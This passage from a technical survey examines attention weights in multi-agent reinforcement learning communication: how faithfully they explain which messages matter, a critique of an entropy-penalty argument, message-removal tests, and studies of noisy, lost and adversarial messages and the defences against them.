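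In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran such an experiment on small language models. They raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which had seemed to help the models keep track of context. This increased attention to these tokens by 16–24% but didn't improve predictions on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and there were signs of harm on a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they get. However, they checked the rise in attention only at short distances, and the LLaMA results come from only two runs per model.

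Some of this carries over to teams. The test with equal weights is the same as the previous section's comparison with averaging, so that comparison should come first. In SHAPES, attention did no better than averaging when all four agents wanted red, so there is little reason to study the weights in that version. A team of five also has far fewer weights than a film review has words, which leaves less room for alternative explanations. But a car that can only brake or accelerate will often do the same thing under many different weights.

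### A test on robot teams

The fullest test on cooperating agents is by Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*. They trained teams of three, four and five simulated robots on three VMAS tasks:

- In Blind Navigation, each robot has to reach its own goal without colliding with the others.
- In Blind Passage, the team has to get through a narrow gap in a wall and arrive in formation.
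- In Blind Discovery, the robots search for a landmark, and at least two have to reach it at the same time.

The robots couldn't sense each other, so they had to rely on messages. Each policy had one GATv2 layer, and every robot could receive messages from all the others.

An explanation in this study gives each link a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much of the link to keep. Kailas and colleagues compared three ways to produce these numbers. GraphMask looks for the smallest set of links that leaves the output almost unchanged, and keeps or drops each link completely. GNNExplainer searches for partial values that preserve as much information about the output as possible. Attention Explainer uses the attention weights without any search.

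To judge an explanation $G_S$ of the full graph $G$, they ran the policy $F$ on the explanation alone and on its complement, which contains whatever the explanation leaves out:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)|$$

Positive fidelity, $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, is high if removing the explained links changes the output a lot, which means those links were necessary. Negative fidelity, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, is low if the explained links are enough to reproduce the output. Delta fidelity is the difference, $\mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-$. Suppose a robot's output is 0.8 with all its links, 0.7 with only the explained links and 0.1 with only the other links. Then $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ is 0.7, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$ is 0.1 and delta fidelity is 0.6.

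A further measure, unfaithfulness, compares the probabilities of the possible actions:

$$1 - \exp\!\big(-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(F(G)\,\|\,F(G_S))\big)$$

It is 0 if the explanation reproduces the probabilities exactly and approaches 1 as the two sets of probabilities move apart. A divergence of 0.1 gives 0.10, and a divergence of 2 gives 0.86.

Kailas and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each setting and averaged the measures over time steps. With ordinary training, GNNExplainer tended to have the highest delta fidelity, followed by the raw weights and then GraphMask. The raw weights did marginally better than GNNExplainer on unfaithfulness in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four. So the weights of an ordinary policy contained information about which links mattered, but GNNExplainer's search tended to find a better explanation as measured by delta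 fidelity, the main measure.

Using partial explanations puts spread-out weights at a disadvantage. If a robot gives five links a weight of 0.2 each, the explanation keeps 20% of every link and the complement keeps 80%. The complement may then reproduce the output better than the explanation, even if all five links matter equally.

### Training for sharper weights

Kailas and colleagues then added a penalty on attention entropy, which is highest when all of a receiver's weights are equal:

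$$L = L_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha_i) = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss, and $\lambda$ was 10 in Blind Navigation and 50 in the other two tasks. For five links, the entropy is 1.61 if the weights are equal and 0 if one link has all the weight.

After this training, the raw weights did better than GNNExplainer on both delta fidelity and unfaithfulness in all three tasks and for all team sizes. GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask became more faithful, but its delta fidelity didn't improve because its explanations reproduced the output better while becoming less necessary to it.

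When Kailas and colleagues moved trained Blind Navigation policies to teams with one to three extra robots, the raw weights' advantage over GNNExplainer shrank as the teams grew, until the two were roughly interchangeable. The researchers suggest that the penalty's effect fades at team sizes the policy never trained on.

They conclude that the penalty reduces performance little or not at all. The table gives their mean rewards and their completion times in steps.

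| Task and team size | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | Time without penalty | Time with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 | 2.32 | 2.29 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| Navigation, 4 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| Navigation, 5 | 4.75 | 4.64 | 200.9 | 175.9 |
| Passage, 3 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 45.4 | 49.0 |
| Passage, 4 | 44.5 | 32.1 | 119.5 | 119.7 |
| Passage, 5 | 37.9 | 33.2 | 84.9 | 100.2 |
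| Discovery, 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 112.4 | 145.2 |
| Discovery, 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 95.2 | 134.8 |
| Discovery, 5 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 113.3 | 109.0 |

The penalty lowered the reward in seven of the nine settings and lengthened the completion time in seven. Most of these changes are small compared with the spread between episodes, but with four robots in Passage, the reward fell by 28%, about 2.7 standard errors for 50 episodes. In the same setting, more robots reached their goals, raising the success rate from 0.69 to 1.00, but the share of episodes without a collision between robots fell from 0.58 to 0.32. With four robots in Discovery, the search took 42% longer, although this difference is only about 1.8 standard errors.

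"Little or no cost" is therefore a fair description of Blind Navigation but too generous for the other two tasks. Anyone who uses the penalty should measure how it affects performance on their own task over several training runs, because the spread between episodes doesn't include the variation between separately trained policies.

### Does lower entropy separate an explanation from its complement?

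Kailas and colleagues support the penalty with a theoretical argument. They measure the gap between an explanation based on attention weights and its complement as

$$D(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} \big|\alpha_{ij} - (1-\alpha_{ij})\big| = \sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$$

They show that equal weights give the smallest possible $D$ and the largest possible entropy, and that $D$ is larger when each robot puts all its weight on one link. From this, and because $D$ and the negative entropy are both convex, they conclude that lowering the entropy increases $D$.

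This doesn't follow, because two functions can share a minimum without rising together everywhere else. Consider these possible weights for one receiver with five links:

| Weights | Entropy | Receiver's share of $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.61 | 3.0 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 3.0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The entropy falls by almost half from the second row to the third, but the gap also shrinks. The third row has the same gap as equal weights, even though its receiver ignores three of its five links.

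The reason is that $D$ depends only on the largest weight. If no weight is above 0.5, every term $|2\alpha_{ij}-1|$ equals $1-2\alpha_{ij}$, and since the weights sum to 1, the terms for a receiver with $N$ links sum to $N-2$. If the largest weight $\alpha_{\max}$ is above 0.5, the sum is

$$N - 2 + 4\,(\alpha_{\max} - 0.5)$$

Entropy can therefore fall from 1.61 to 0.69 without changing the gap. Below 0.69, which is $\ln 2$, some weight must be above 0.5, so the gap is wider than with equal weights. A penalty strong enough to push the entropy below 0.69 does what Kailas and colleagues want, but a weaker one may not.

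A wide gap also wouldn't guarantee a good explanation, because $D$ has the same value whichever link gets the largest weight and doesn't depend on the policy's output. Kailas and colleagues hypothesize that a wider gap leads to better fidelity, and their experiments are the evidence for it.

Those experiments don't need the argument about $D$. In a policy with a single attention layer, a message with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the aggregate. If a robot puts all its weight on one link, keeping only that link reproduces its output exactly, so the weights are a faithful explanation almost by construction. The penalty moves policies towards this case. It therefore trains a different policy, which uses fewer messages and whose weights show which ones, rather than making the weights of an existing policy easier to trust.

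In the policies that Kailas and colleagues describe, the attention layer also handles a robot's own observation, as a link from the robot to itself. Removing that link takes away the robot's knowledge of its own position and goal, so an explanation could score well by finding this link while giving little information about which teammate mattered. The study also lacks a random explanation as a baseline, which Shin and colleagues include. With several rounds, the argument about weights of 0 fails, because a sender with a weight of 0 in the last round can still reach the receiver through a teammate.

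### Removing and swapping messages

Changing a message and observing what the receiver does is the direct way to find out whether the message mattered. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest such interventions to find out what agents derive from learned messages. They present no experiments in this position paper, and they warn that many methods for explaining a trained network produce measures with little predictive power. An explanation should therefore have to predict something, such as which message's removal will change an action.

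The test uses a trained policy and a set of situations recorded during ordinary episodes. For each receiver, the experimenter computes the action probabilities with all messages present, then removes one sender's message and computes them again, keeping the observation, memory and other messages the same. If removing a message lowers a car's probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.3, that message had an effect of 0.6. For robots with continuous controls, the effect is the distance between the average forces with and without the message.

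The method of removing a message matters. Leaving it out of the softmax redistributes its weight to the other messages. Setting its weight to 0 after the softmax shrinks the aggregate, a change that may never have occurred in training. Replacing the message with zeros before the softmax can still leave it with a positive weight, as happens with closed gates in BEPAL. A receiver might then react to the unusual input rather than the missing information.

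Swapping the message for one that the same sender sent in another episode avoids some of this, because the replacement has a normal size and format even though its content is wrong for the situation. Averaging the results over, say, 20 different replacements prevents one unusual message from deciding the outcome. A swap can also change the weight, because the new message has its own key. Running the test both with the original weight held fixed and with the weight recomputed shows how much of the effect comes from the content.

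The experimenter then ranks the senders by weight and by effect for each receiver and time step, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. Another useful measure is how often the sender with the highest weight had the largest effect. With four teammates, guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The senders can also be ranked by contribution and by distance from the receiver, and each ranking compared with the effects. If distance predicts the effects as well as the weights do, the weights add little to what an observer could already see.

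This ranking should exclude the receiver's link to itself, because that link carries the receiver's own information rather than a teammate's message. Since some messages may be duplicates, they should be removed in pairs as well as one at a time. For a team of five, that means four single removals and six pair removals for each receiver.

A message can also matter later without changing the next action. In *What are you saying?*, Meli, Morasso and colleagues studied three agents that had to reach three targets without colliding. The agents' learned messages went directly into each other's policy networks, without attention. The researchers first used integrated gradients, which add up an output's gradients as the input moves from a neutral value to its actual one. By this measure, the messages had no significant influence on the actions, which depended mostly on the agent's velocity and the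 position of one target.

Meli and colleagues then applied a causal discovery method to recordings of the trained agents. The method looks for variables that help predict others at a later time, after accounting for the rest. It did find links between two agents' messages and each other's position and velocity. The two agents were heading for targets close together, and Meli and colleagues conclude that the agents used messages to avoid a collision.

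These are preliminary results from one small task, and the second method only observed the agents. It assumes, among other things, that no unrecorded variable influences both sides of a link. The disagreement is still a good reason to measure delayed effects by intervention. An experimenter can run the simulator twice from the same state with the same random numbers, for ten or twenty steps each time, and remove a message once in one of the runs. Differences in the agents' paths, collisions and reward show what the message changed, including anything the receiver stored in memory or passed on.

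Shuffling a receiver's attention weights among its messages, as Jain and Wallace did with words, shows whether the receiver's action depends on which message gets which weight. If the action rarely changes, a picture of the weights explains little about it. The whole procedure should cover several separately trained teams, because Wiegreffe and Pinter found that on some data the weights varied considerably between training runs.

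These checks take more computation than plotting the weights, but not much for a small team. Removing each message once takes 20 extra evaluations per time step for five agents and 380 for twenty. Ranking the messages by gradient takes less computation, but gradients describe only the effect of small changes to a message. For large teams, an experimenter can use the gradients to choose a few dozen messages to remove, and also remove some at random to find important messages that the gradients missed. An attacker could use the same ranking to choose a message to corrupt.

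## Testing the weights against noisy, lost and hostile messages

Most of the experiments so far used perfect links and honest teammates. Outside a simulator, random noise can change the numbers in a message, and some messages never arrive. An attacker can also alter a message in transit. A teammate can send misleading messages, either because an attacker controls it or because its reward conflicts with the team's.

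A misleading broadcast is the same for every receiver, while an attacker on the links can tailor each copy but needs access to each link. Some studies allow the attacker only small changes, which are hard to detect, and others allow any change to a minority of the messages. A defence that works under one of these limits can fail under the other.

Few published methods have been tested against noisy, lost or hostile messages. In their survey, Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues track five practical constraints: communication range, team size, bandwidth, noise and message loss. They don't track hostile messages. They conclude that researchers have not yet fully accounted for noise and loss, and name only MAGEC and the GPPO family as resilient to noise. MAGEC also keeps working when patrolling robots drop out. The survey doesn't list either as using attention, so these results don't show how attention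 weights behave when messages are unreliable.

### Random noise

Suppose ten messages arrive, and each value carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise in the aggregate then has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2}$$

If ten messages carry independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, weighting them equally leaves noise of $0.32\sigma$ in the aggregate. Giving one message a weight of 0.9 and splitting the rest among the other nine leaves $0.90\sigma$, almost three times as much. If all ten messages report the same position, equal weighting is clearly better, because it keeps the report and removes most of the noise. But if only one message contains the position, giving that message the 0.9 weight makes the signal-to-noise ratio about three times as high.

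Noise in a key also changes the weights. With keys of 16 numbers and query entries of typical size 1, noise of 0.5 in each key entry shifts the score by about 0.5. This multiplies or divides the message's weight relative to another's by about 1.65, which can reverse a near-tie but will rarely overturn a lead of 3.

In experiments, random noise does little harm compared with a deliberate attack of the same size. In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that random changes had no effect on a group of vehicles that shared sensor data, but deliberate changes within the same limits were very damaging. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found that Gaussian noise was the weakest of the four attacks they tried.

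In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced whole messages with random ones in T2MAC, a system whose agents learn which teammates to communicate with. Its win rate on a StarCraft map fell from 81.2% to 32.1%. An attack trained to do as much harm as possible lowered it only slightly further, to 27.8%. In the traffic junction task, random messages did slightly more harm than the trained attack, so the trained attack was probably not the worst case there.

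*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes MARC, which computes messages with an attention module and compresses them with a discrete cosine transform, which is also used in image files. The receiver inverts the transform, so an error in one transmitted number would spread across the restored message.

### Lost messages

When a message is lost, softmax redistributes its weight among the others. In the earlier example, a receiver gave weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to values of 10, 4 and −2, for an aggregate of 9.34. If the first message is lost, the aggregate drops to 3.4. If the third is lost, it rises only to 9.45. Under averaging, losing either message would move the aggregate by 3.

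Attention makes most lost messages harmless but a few of them serious. The receiver may also be unable to tell that messages are missing, because the remaining weights still sum to 1. Giving it the number of messages received as an extra input would help, as long as training includes episodes with lost messages.

Direct evidence on random loss is thin. Yu and colleagues mention one early system, TMC from 2020, that provides some robustness to it.

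### When a sender can raise its own weight

Attention can protect a receiver from a poor source. If three good messages score 0 and a faulty one scores −5, the faulty message gets 0.2% of the weight, compared with 25% under averaging. But this works only if something in the message or its link marks it as faulty. With dot-product attention, the sender writes the key used to compute the score, so it can influence its own weight.

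Now let the fourth message be hostile, with a key that gives it a score of 5. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+3} = 0.98$$

Averaging four messages would give a single hostile one 25% of the weight. If the three honest values are 1 and the hostile value is −1, the aggregate is 0.5 under averaging but −0.96 under attention, because the honest teammates have almost no influence.

The form of the score determines how many receivers one such message can affect. With the original GAT score, a message that ranks highest for one receiver ranks highest for all. With dot products, a key that scores 5 for a receiver with query $q$ scores −5 for a receiver with query $-q$, so a single broadcast can't dominate both, though an attacker who alters each copy separately could.

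Some inputs to the attention score are harder for a sender to fake. If the receiver uses its own sensors to measure the distance to the sender, as some robots can, the sender can't change that part of the score by rewriting its message. The receiver can also check the message's contents against its own observations.

### Limiting the damage

A designer can limit a hostile message by bounding both its score and its value. Suppose the receiver rescales every query and key to length 1 and multiplies their dot product by a fixed number $s$. All scores then lie between $-s$ and $s$, and the weight of one hostile message among $n$ can't exceed

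$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-2s}}$$

For four messages and $s=1$, the limit is 71% of the weight, which the hostile message reaches only if the honest ones all have the lowest possible score. If the honest ones score 0, the hostile message gets 48%. Limiting each entry of the key and query to between −1 and 1 gives much weaker protection. With 16 entries, the hostile message's score can still reach 4, which gives it 95% of the weight if the three honest messages score 0.

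Bounding the scores doesn't limit a message's influence unless the values are bounded too. A message with a weight of 0.002 and a value of 5,000 adds 10 to the aggregate, and averaging has the same weakness. If no value vector is longer than $V$, a hostile message with weight $\alpha$ can move the aggregate of the other messages by at most $2\alpha V$. The receiver has to enforce both bounds itself, because a hostile sender can ignore them.

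The bound on scores also limits honest messages. With $s=1$, the most useful of 50 messages can get at most 13% of the weight, so the bound reintroduces the dilution that attention was meant to prevent. Even a small change in the aggregate can alter an action, for example when a car is close to the point where it brakes.

### Attacks on a trained TarMAC team

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, attacked TarMAC at the traffic junction. They controlled one car's messages but not its driving, and used reinforcement learning to alter the messages in ways that lowered the team's reward. A penalty kept the altered messages close to the originals. The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals from five runs. The defence in the last column is a message filter, described below.

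| Task | No attack | Attack | Attack with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, up to 5 cars | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 87.2 ± 4.7% | 96.4 ± 1.4% |
| Hard, up to 20 cars | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 88.8 ± 7.3% | 93.2 ± 8.1% |

The attack clearly worked on the easy task. On the hard one, the intervals are too wide to tell how much harm it did or whether the filter helped. The same kind of attack cut CommNet's returns by 40% and 33% on two versions of predator-prey, but the tasks and measures differ, so these results don't show whether averaging or attention is more vulnerable. Xue and colleagues report only the team's results, so we also can't tell whether the hostile car gained attention weight through its key.

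### Manipulation without an attacker

An agent can also learn to send misleading messages by training on its own reward. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a cooperative team to communicate. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one and trained it on its own reward while keeping the others' networks fixed. In two of the three tasks, six agents earned reward for being the first to visit parts of a map. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without occupying the same cell.

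The selfish agent learned to manipulate the others. Compared with a selfish agent that couldn't send messages, it earned 128% more on the first map, 229% more on a map split into two areas and 112% more in the navigation task. On the first map, the cooperative agents' average return fell from 67.1 to 45.6. A silent selfish agent lowered it only to 58.6, so most of the loss came from the messages.

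To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. The reconstructions matched what the cooperative agents saw, but the selfish agent's messages decoded to false maps of where it had been. A gate on sending would only let an agent withhold information, whereas this agent sent false information. Its reward included no term for deception, and when the agents didn't compete for the same resources, its messages made no difference to performance.

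When the cooperative agents resumed training alongside the selfish one, their return on the first map recovered to 60.8, and the selfish agent's fell from 103.7 to 32.9. Retraining can therefore neutralize a manipulator, but only if the manipulator is present during training.

Blumenkamp and Prorok's system combined messages by graph convolution rather than attention. It had no learned weight for each message, so the selfish agent succeeded through the content of its messages alone. With attention, the agent could also have learned a key that gave its messages more weight, but this remains to be tested.

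### More honest teammates

Extra honest messages should dilute a hostile one, and in Tu and colleagues' experiments they did. Their vehicles shared features extracted from laser scans to detect nearby objects. One vehicle sent an altered message in which no number changed by more than 0.1. The table gives a detection score from 0 to 100 for four ways of combining the messages. The first is a plain mean, and the other three use a graph network with a mean, a median or a softened median.

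| Aggregation | 2 vehicles, attacked | 4 vehicles, attacked | 6 vehicles, attacked | 6 vehicles, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.9 | 12.9 | 41.8 | 92.4 |
| Graph network, mean | 7.6 | 52.3 | 76.2 | 92.9 |
| Graph network, median | 12.8 | 67.7 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| Graph network, soft median | 21.5 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 92.5 |

Vehicle totals include attackers. With the graph network's mean, the score under attack rose from 7.6 with one honest vehicle to 76.2 with five. The median scored higher than the mean under attack, but about two points lower without an attack when there were six vehicles. With four vehicles, adding a second attacker lowered the score from 52.3 to 28.3 when the two planned their changes together, and to 39.0 when they didn't.

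Tu and colleagues studied object detection, not reinforcement learning, and didn't test attention. A calculation suggests that attention would benefit less from having more honest agents. The table shows the weight of one hostile message when its score is 5 higher than every honest score, and when bounds with $s=1$ limit that difference to 2.

| Honest messages | Averaging | Lead of 5 | Lead limited to 2 |
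|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 98% | 71% |
| 5 | 17% | 97% | 60% |
| 20 | 5% | 88% | 27% |
| 100 | 1% | 60% | 7% |

With a lead of 5, even 100 honest teammates leave the hostile message with more than half the weight.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training exposes agents to attacks while they learn. In Tu and colleagues' tests with four vehicles, it raised the score under attack from 52.3 to 90.0, as good as the score with no attack. The training has to cover attacks at least as strong as those the team will face. Against three attackers, a network trained against one scored 75.3, while a network trained against three scored 88.5.

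Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, found that adversarial training did no better than no defence. The likely reason is that their attacker could replace up to three messages completely, and training can't cover every possible replacement. Tu and colleagues' attacker could only change each number slightly. Yu and colleagues' results fall in between, since adversarial training helped against strong attacks but slightly slowed the team when there was no attack.

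### Filtering and repairing messages

In Xue and colleagues' filter, a detector estimates whether each message is malicious, and a second network tries to restore the messages that the detector flags. Replacing either part with random choices largely removed the benefit. The filter needs labelled examples that pair each altered message with its original, so whoever trains it has to simulate the attack first.

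The repair is plausible because the altered messages were still close to the originals. If an attacker replaces a message completely, nothing of the original is left to restore. Yu and colleagues similarly object that correcting messages isn't very practical, because useful messages contain information the receiver doesn't have.

An attacker can learn to get around a fixed filter. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and retrained the attack on CommNet, returns fell by around 30% and 20% on the two versions of predator-prey. Their full method, R-MACRL, therefore trains a growing collection of attacks and filters against each other and uses a mixture of the filters. For TarMAC, this improved the expected return over a single filter from −4.24 to −4.08 on the easy junction and from −9.80 to −9.33 on the hard one, gains of about 4% and 5%.

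### Voting over random subsets

AME, the defence that Sun and colleagues propose, combines decisions based on small subsets of messages, without trying to identify the hostile ones. During training, an agent acts on only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step. When deployed, it runs the same policy on every possible subset of $k$ messages and takes the action chosen most often. For continuous controls, it takes the median of the actions.

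With nine agents, each receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are hostile, 15 pairs contain only honest ones. That is more than half, so the median must lie within the range of actions produced by honest pairs. Hostile messages can influence the other 13 pairs, so a discrete action needs more than 13 votes to guarantee that at least one came from an all-honest pair. This does not guarantee that the action is the best one. If three messages are hostile, only 10 of the 28 pairs are honest and the guarantee for pairs no longer holds. Using single messages would restore it for continuous controls, since five of the eight would be honest. No subset size works unless a majority of the messages are honest.

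Sun and colleagues tested AME on two tasks, one with nine agents collecting food and the other with ten managing inventories. With one or two hostile messages, its reward stayed close to what it was without an attack, and with three it was still higher than the other methods' rewards. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages. The messages in these tests followed fixed rules, but a smaller test on image classification used learned messages.

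AME still beat the undefended agents when it used one random pair of messages without a vote. Part of its robustness must therefore come from using fewer messages. When two of eight messages are hostile, a random pair contains neither of them 54% of the time.

The vote works best when honest messages overlap. If only one of eight teammates has seen the prey, its message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote those 7. In tests by Yu and colleagues, AME did badly even without an attack because agents couldn't use information that only one teammate had. Attention can help most in those same tasks. A designer could still use attention within each subset, since a hostile key could then dominate only the subsets that include it.

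### Estimating reliability

Yu and colleagues' own system, ADMAC, gives each message a separate weight based on how reliable it seems. The receiver starts with a preference for each possible action, based on its history $h_i$, and adds the preferences that each message suggests:

$$u_i = f_B(h_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\, f_M(o_i, m_j)$$

A softmax turns the total $u_i$ into action probabilities. A classifier computes the weight $w_{ij}$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the message and the receiver's own observation and history. If a message places the target in a spot the receiver has just searched, the classifier can give that message a low weight.

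These weights don't have to sum to 1, so a receiver can discount every message at once, and a hostile message can't reduce the weight of an honest one. Because $w_{ij}$ is at most 1, a sender also can't use its key to amplify its message, although the message's content can still mislead the classifier.

The classifier learns from labelled examples. After training the policy, Yu and colleagues replaced some of the messages with random or hostile ones. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would have chosen without interference. By this definition, an altered message can count as reliable and an unaltered one as unreliable.

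The experiments compared ADMAC with an undefended TarMAC baseline, adversarial training and AME on three five-agent tasks, using four kinds of attack that the classifier hadn't trained on. ADMAC did best overall. Most of the gain came from the classifier, since the additive structure alone gave only a little robustness. A perfect classifier would have done better. The comparison with TarMAC can't show what would happen if reliability estimates were added to ordinary attention, because the two systems also combine messages differently.

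Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC is weaker when messages carry unique information, because the receiver then has little to check them against. An earlier method by Mitchell and colleagues (2020) is closer to attention. According to Xue and colleagues, it sets the attention weights with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to defend against random attacks. They consider the method's performance against deliberately designed attacks unclear.

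### Choosing the most vulnerable message

An attacker with limited access has to choose which messages to alter. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, rank them by the size of the gradient of an attack loss with respect to each message. They assume the attacker fully knows the networks and alters messages to only one agent at a time.

The tests covered two communication methods without defences, neither of which uses attention. In one, agents shared their full observations. The other was RIAL, the trial-and-error method from Foerster and colleagues' 2016 paper, with only four possible messages. Across five environments and three attack rates, ranking had "a similar or greater impact than random message selection" in 29 of 30 scenarios.

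That figure includes ties, so ranking didn't necessarily win 29 times. Standen and colleagues also report average rewards for ranked and random selection with each of three loss functions. Ranking led to a lower reward in 37 of 45 comparisons for shared observations and in 27 of 45 for RIAL, but many of the differences were tiny. On the large traffic junction with shared observations, random selection usually did more harm.

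The communication method mattered far more than the ranking. On that junction, attacks raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to as many as 22 when agents shared observations, but to no more than 0.67 with RIAL. Standen and colleagues point out that a receiver can correct small changes to a discrete message by replacing it with the nearest valid one. TarMAC's messages are real-valued, so the receiver has no list of valid messages to choose from.

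With attention, the gradient with respect to each value is proportional to its weight, so for one receiver and one round, gradient size and weight rank the values in the same order. Sharper weights should therefore make an attacker's best target stand out more.

### Do concentrated weights make a team more fragile?

Whether concentrated weights are riskier than equal ones probably depends on whether the fault is random. If one of ten senders fails at random, it has a tenth of the receiver's weight on average, however the receiver distributes it. With equal weights, every failure affects 10% of the weight. If one sender has a weight of 0.9 and the other nine share the rest equally, a random failure affects 90% of the weight one time in ten and about 1% otherwise. An attacker who can choose the sender can affect 90% every time.

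If a hostile sender controls its key, it may take most of the weight regardless of how the weights were distributed before the attack. The range of possible scores therefore matters more than how concentrated the weights were. Training for sharper weights, for example with the entropy penalty from the previous section, could widen that range, because sharper weights need larger gaps between scores.

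Ma and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence. They found that in T2MAC, 30% of the channels between agents carried nearly 70% of the communication. Their method, DMAC, trains an adversary to do as much harm as it can by blocking as few channels as possible, then retrains the team with those channels blocked so that it learns to work without the channels it relies on most. The table gives T2MAC's success rates under the trained attack, which alters messages instead of blocking them.

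| Version | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic junction | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 81.2% | 87.4% | 91.7% | 88.6% |
| Attack, no defence | 27.8% | 30.1% | 45.8% | 37.9% |
| Attack, R-MACRL | 33.2% | 39.8% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| Attack, AME | 37.6% | 42.4% | 50.8% | 40.5% |
| Attack, DMAC | 60.4% | 62.7% | 70.4% | 66.3% |

DMAC also spread communication more evenly across channels. On the StarCraft map, the standard deviation of channel use fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average use hardly changed. Without an attack, the retrained team won 83.7% of games, up from 81.2% before retraining.

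This fits the idea that concentration makes a team fragile, but doesn't separate that effect from others. The retrained team had also practised with missing messages, which could have made it more robust even if its use of the channels had stayed uneven. Channel use also differs from attention weights, because it counts how often two agents communicate over time. A car might give 90% of its weight to one teammate at every step and still spread its attention evenly over the episode, if that teammate keeps changing.

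None of these studies directly tests whether concentrated attention makes a team more vulnerable, because none attacks teams that differ only in how concentrated their weights are. Such an experiment could train copies of one system with different strengths of entropy penalty and keep those that perform equally well without faults. It would then measure how much performance each team loses when every receiver misses a random message, when every receiver misses its highest-weighted message, and when one sender can choose its own key. If concentration itself is the problem, teams with sharper weights should lose much more than the others when the highest-weighted message is removed, but about the same on average when a random message is removed.
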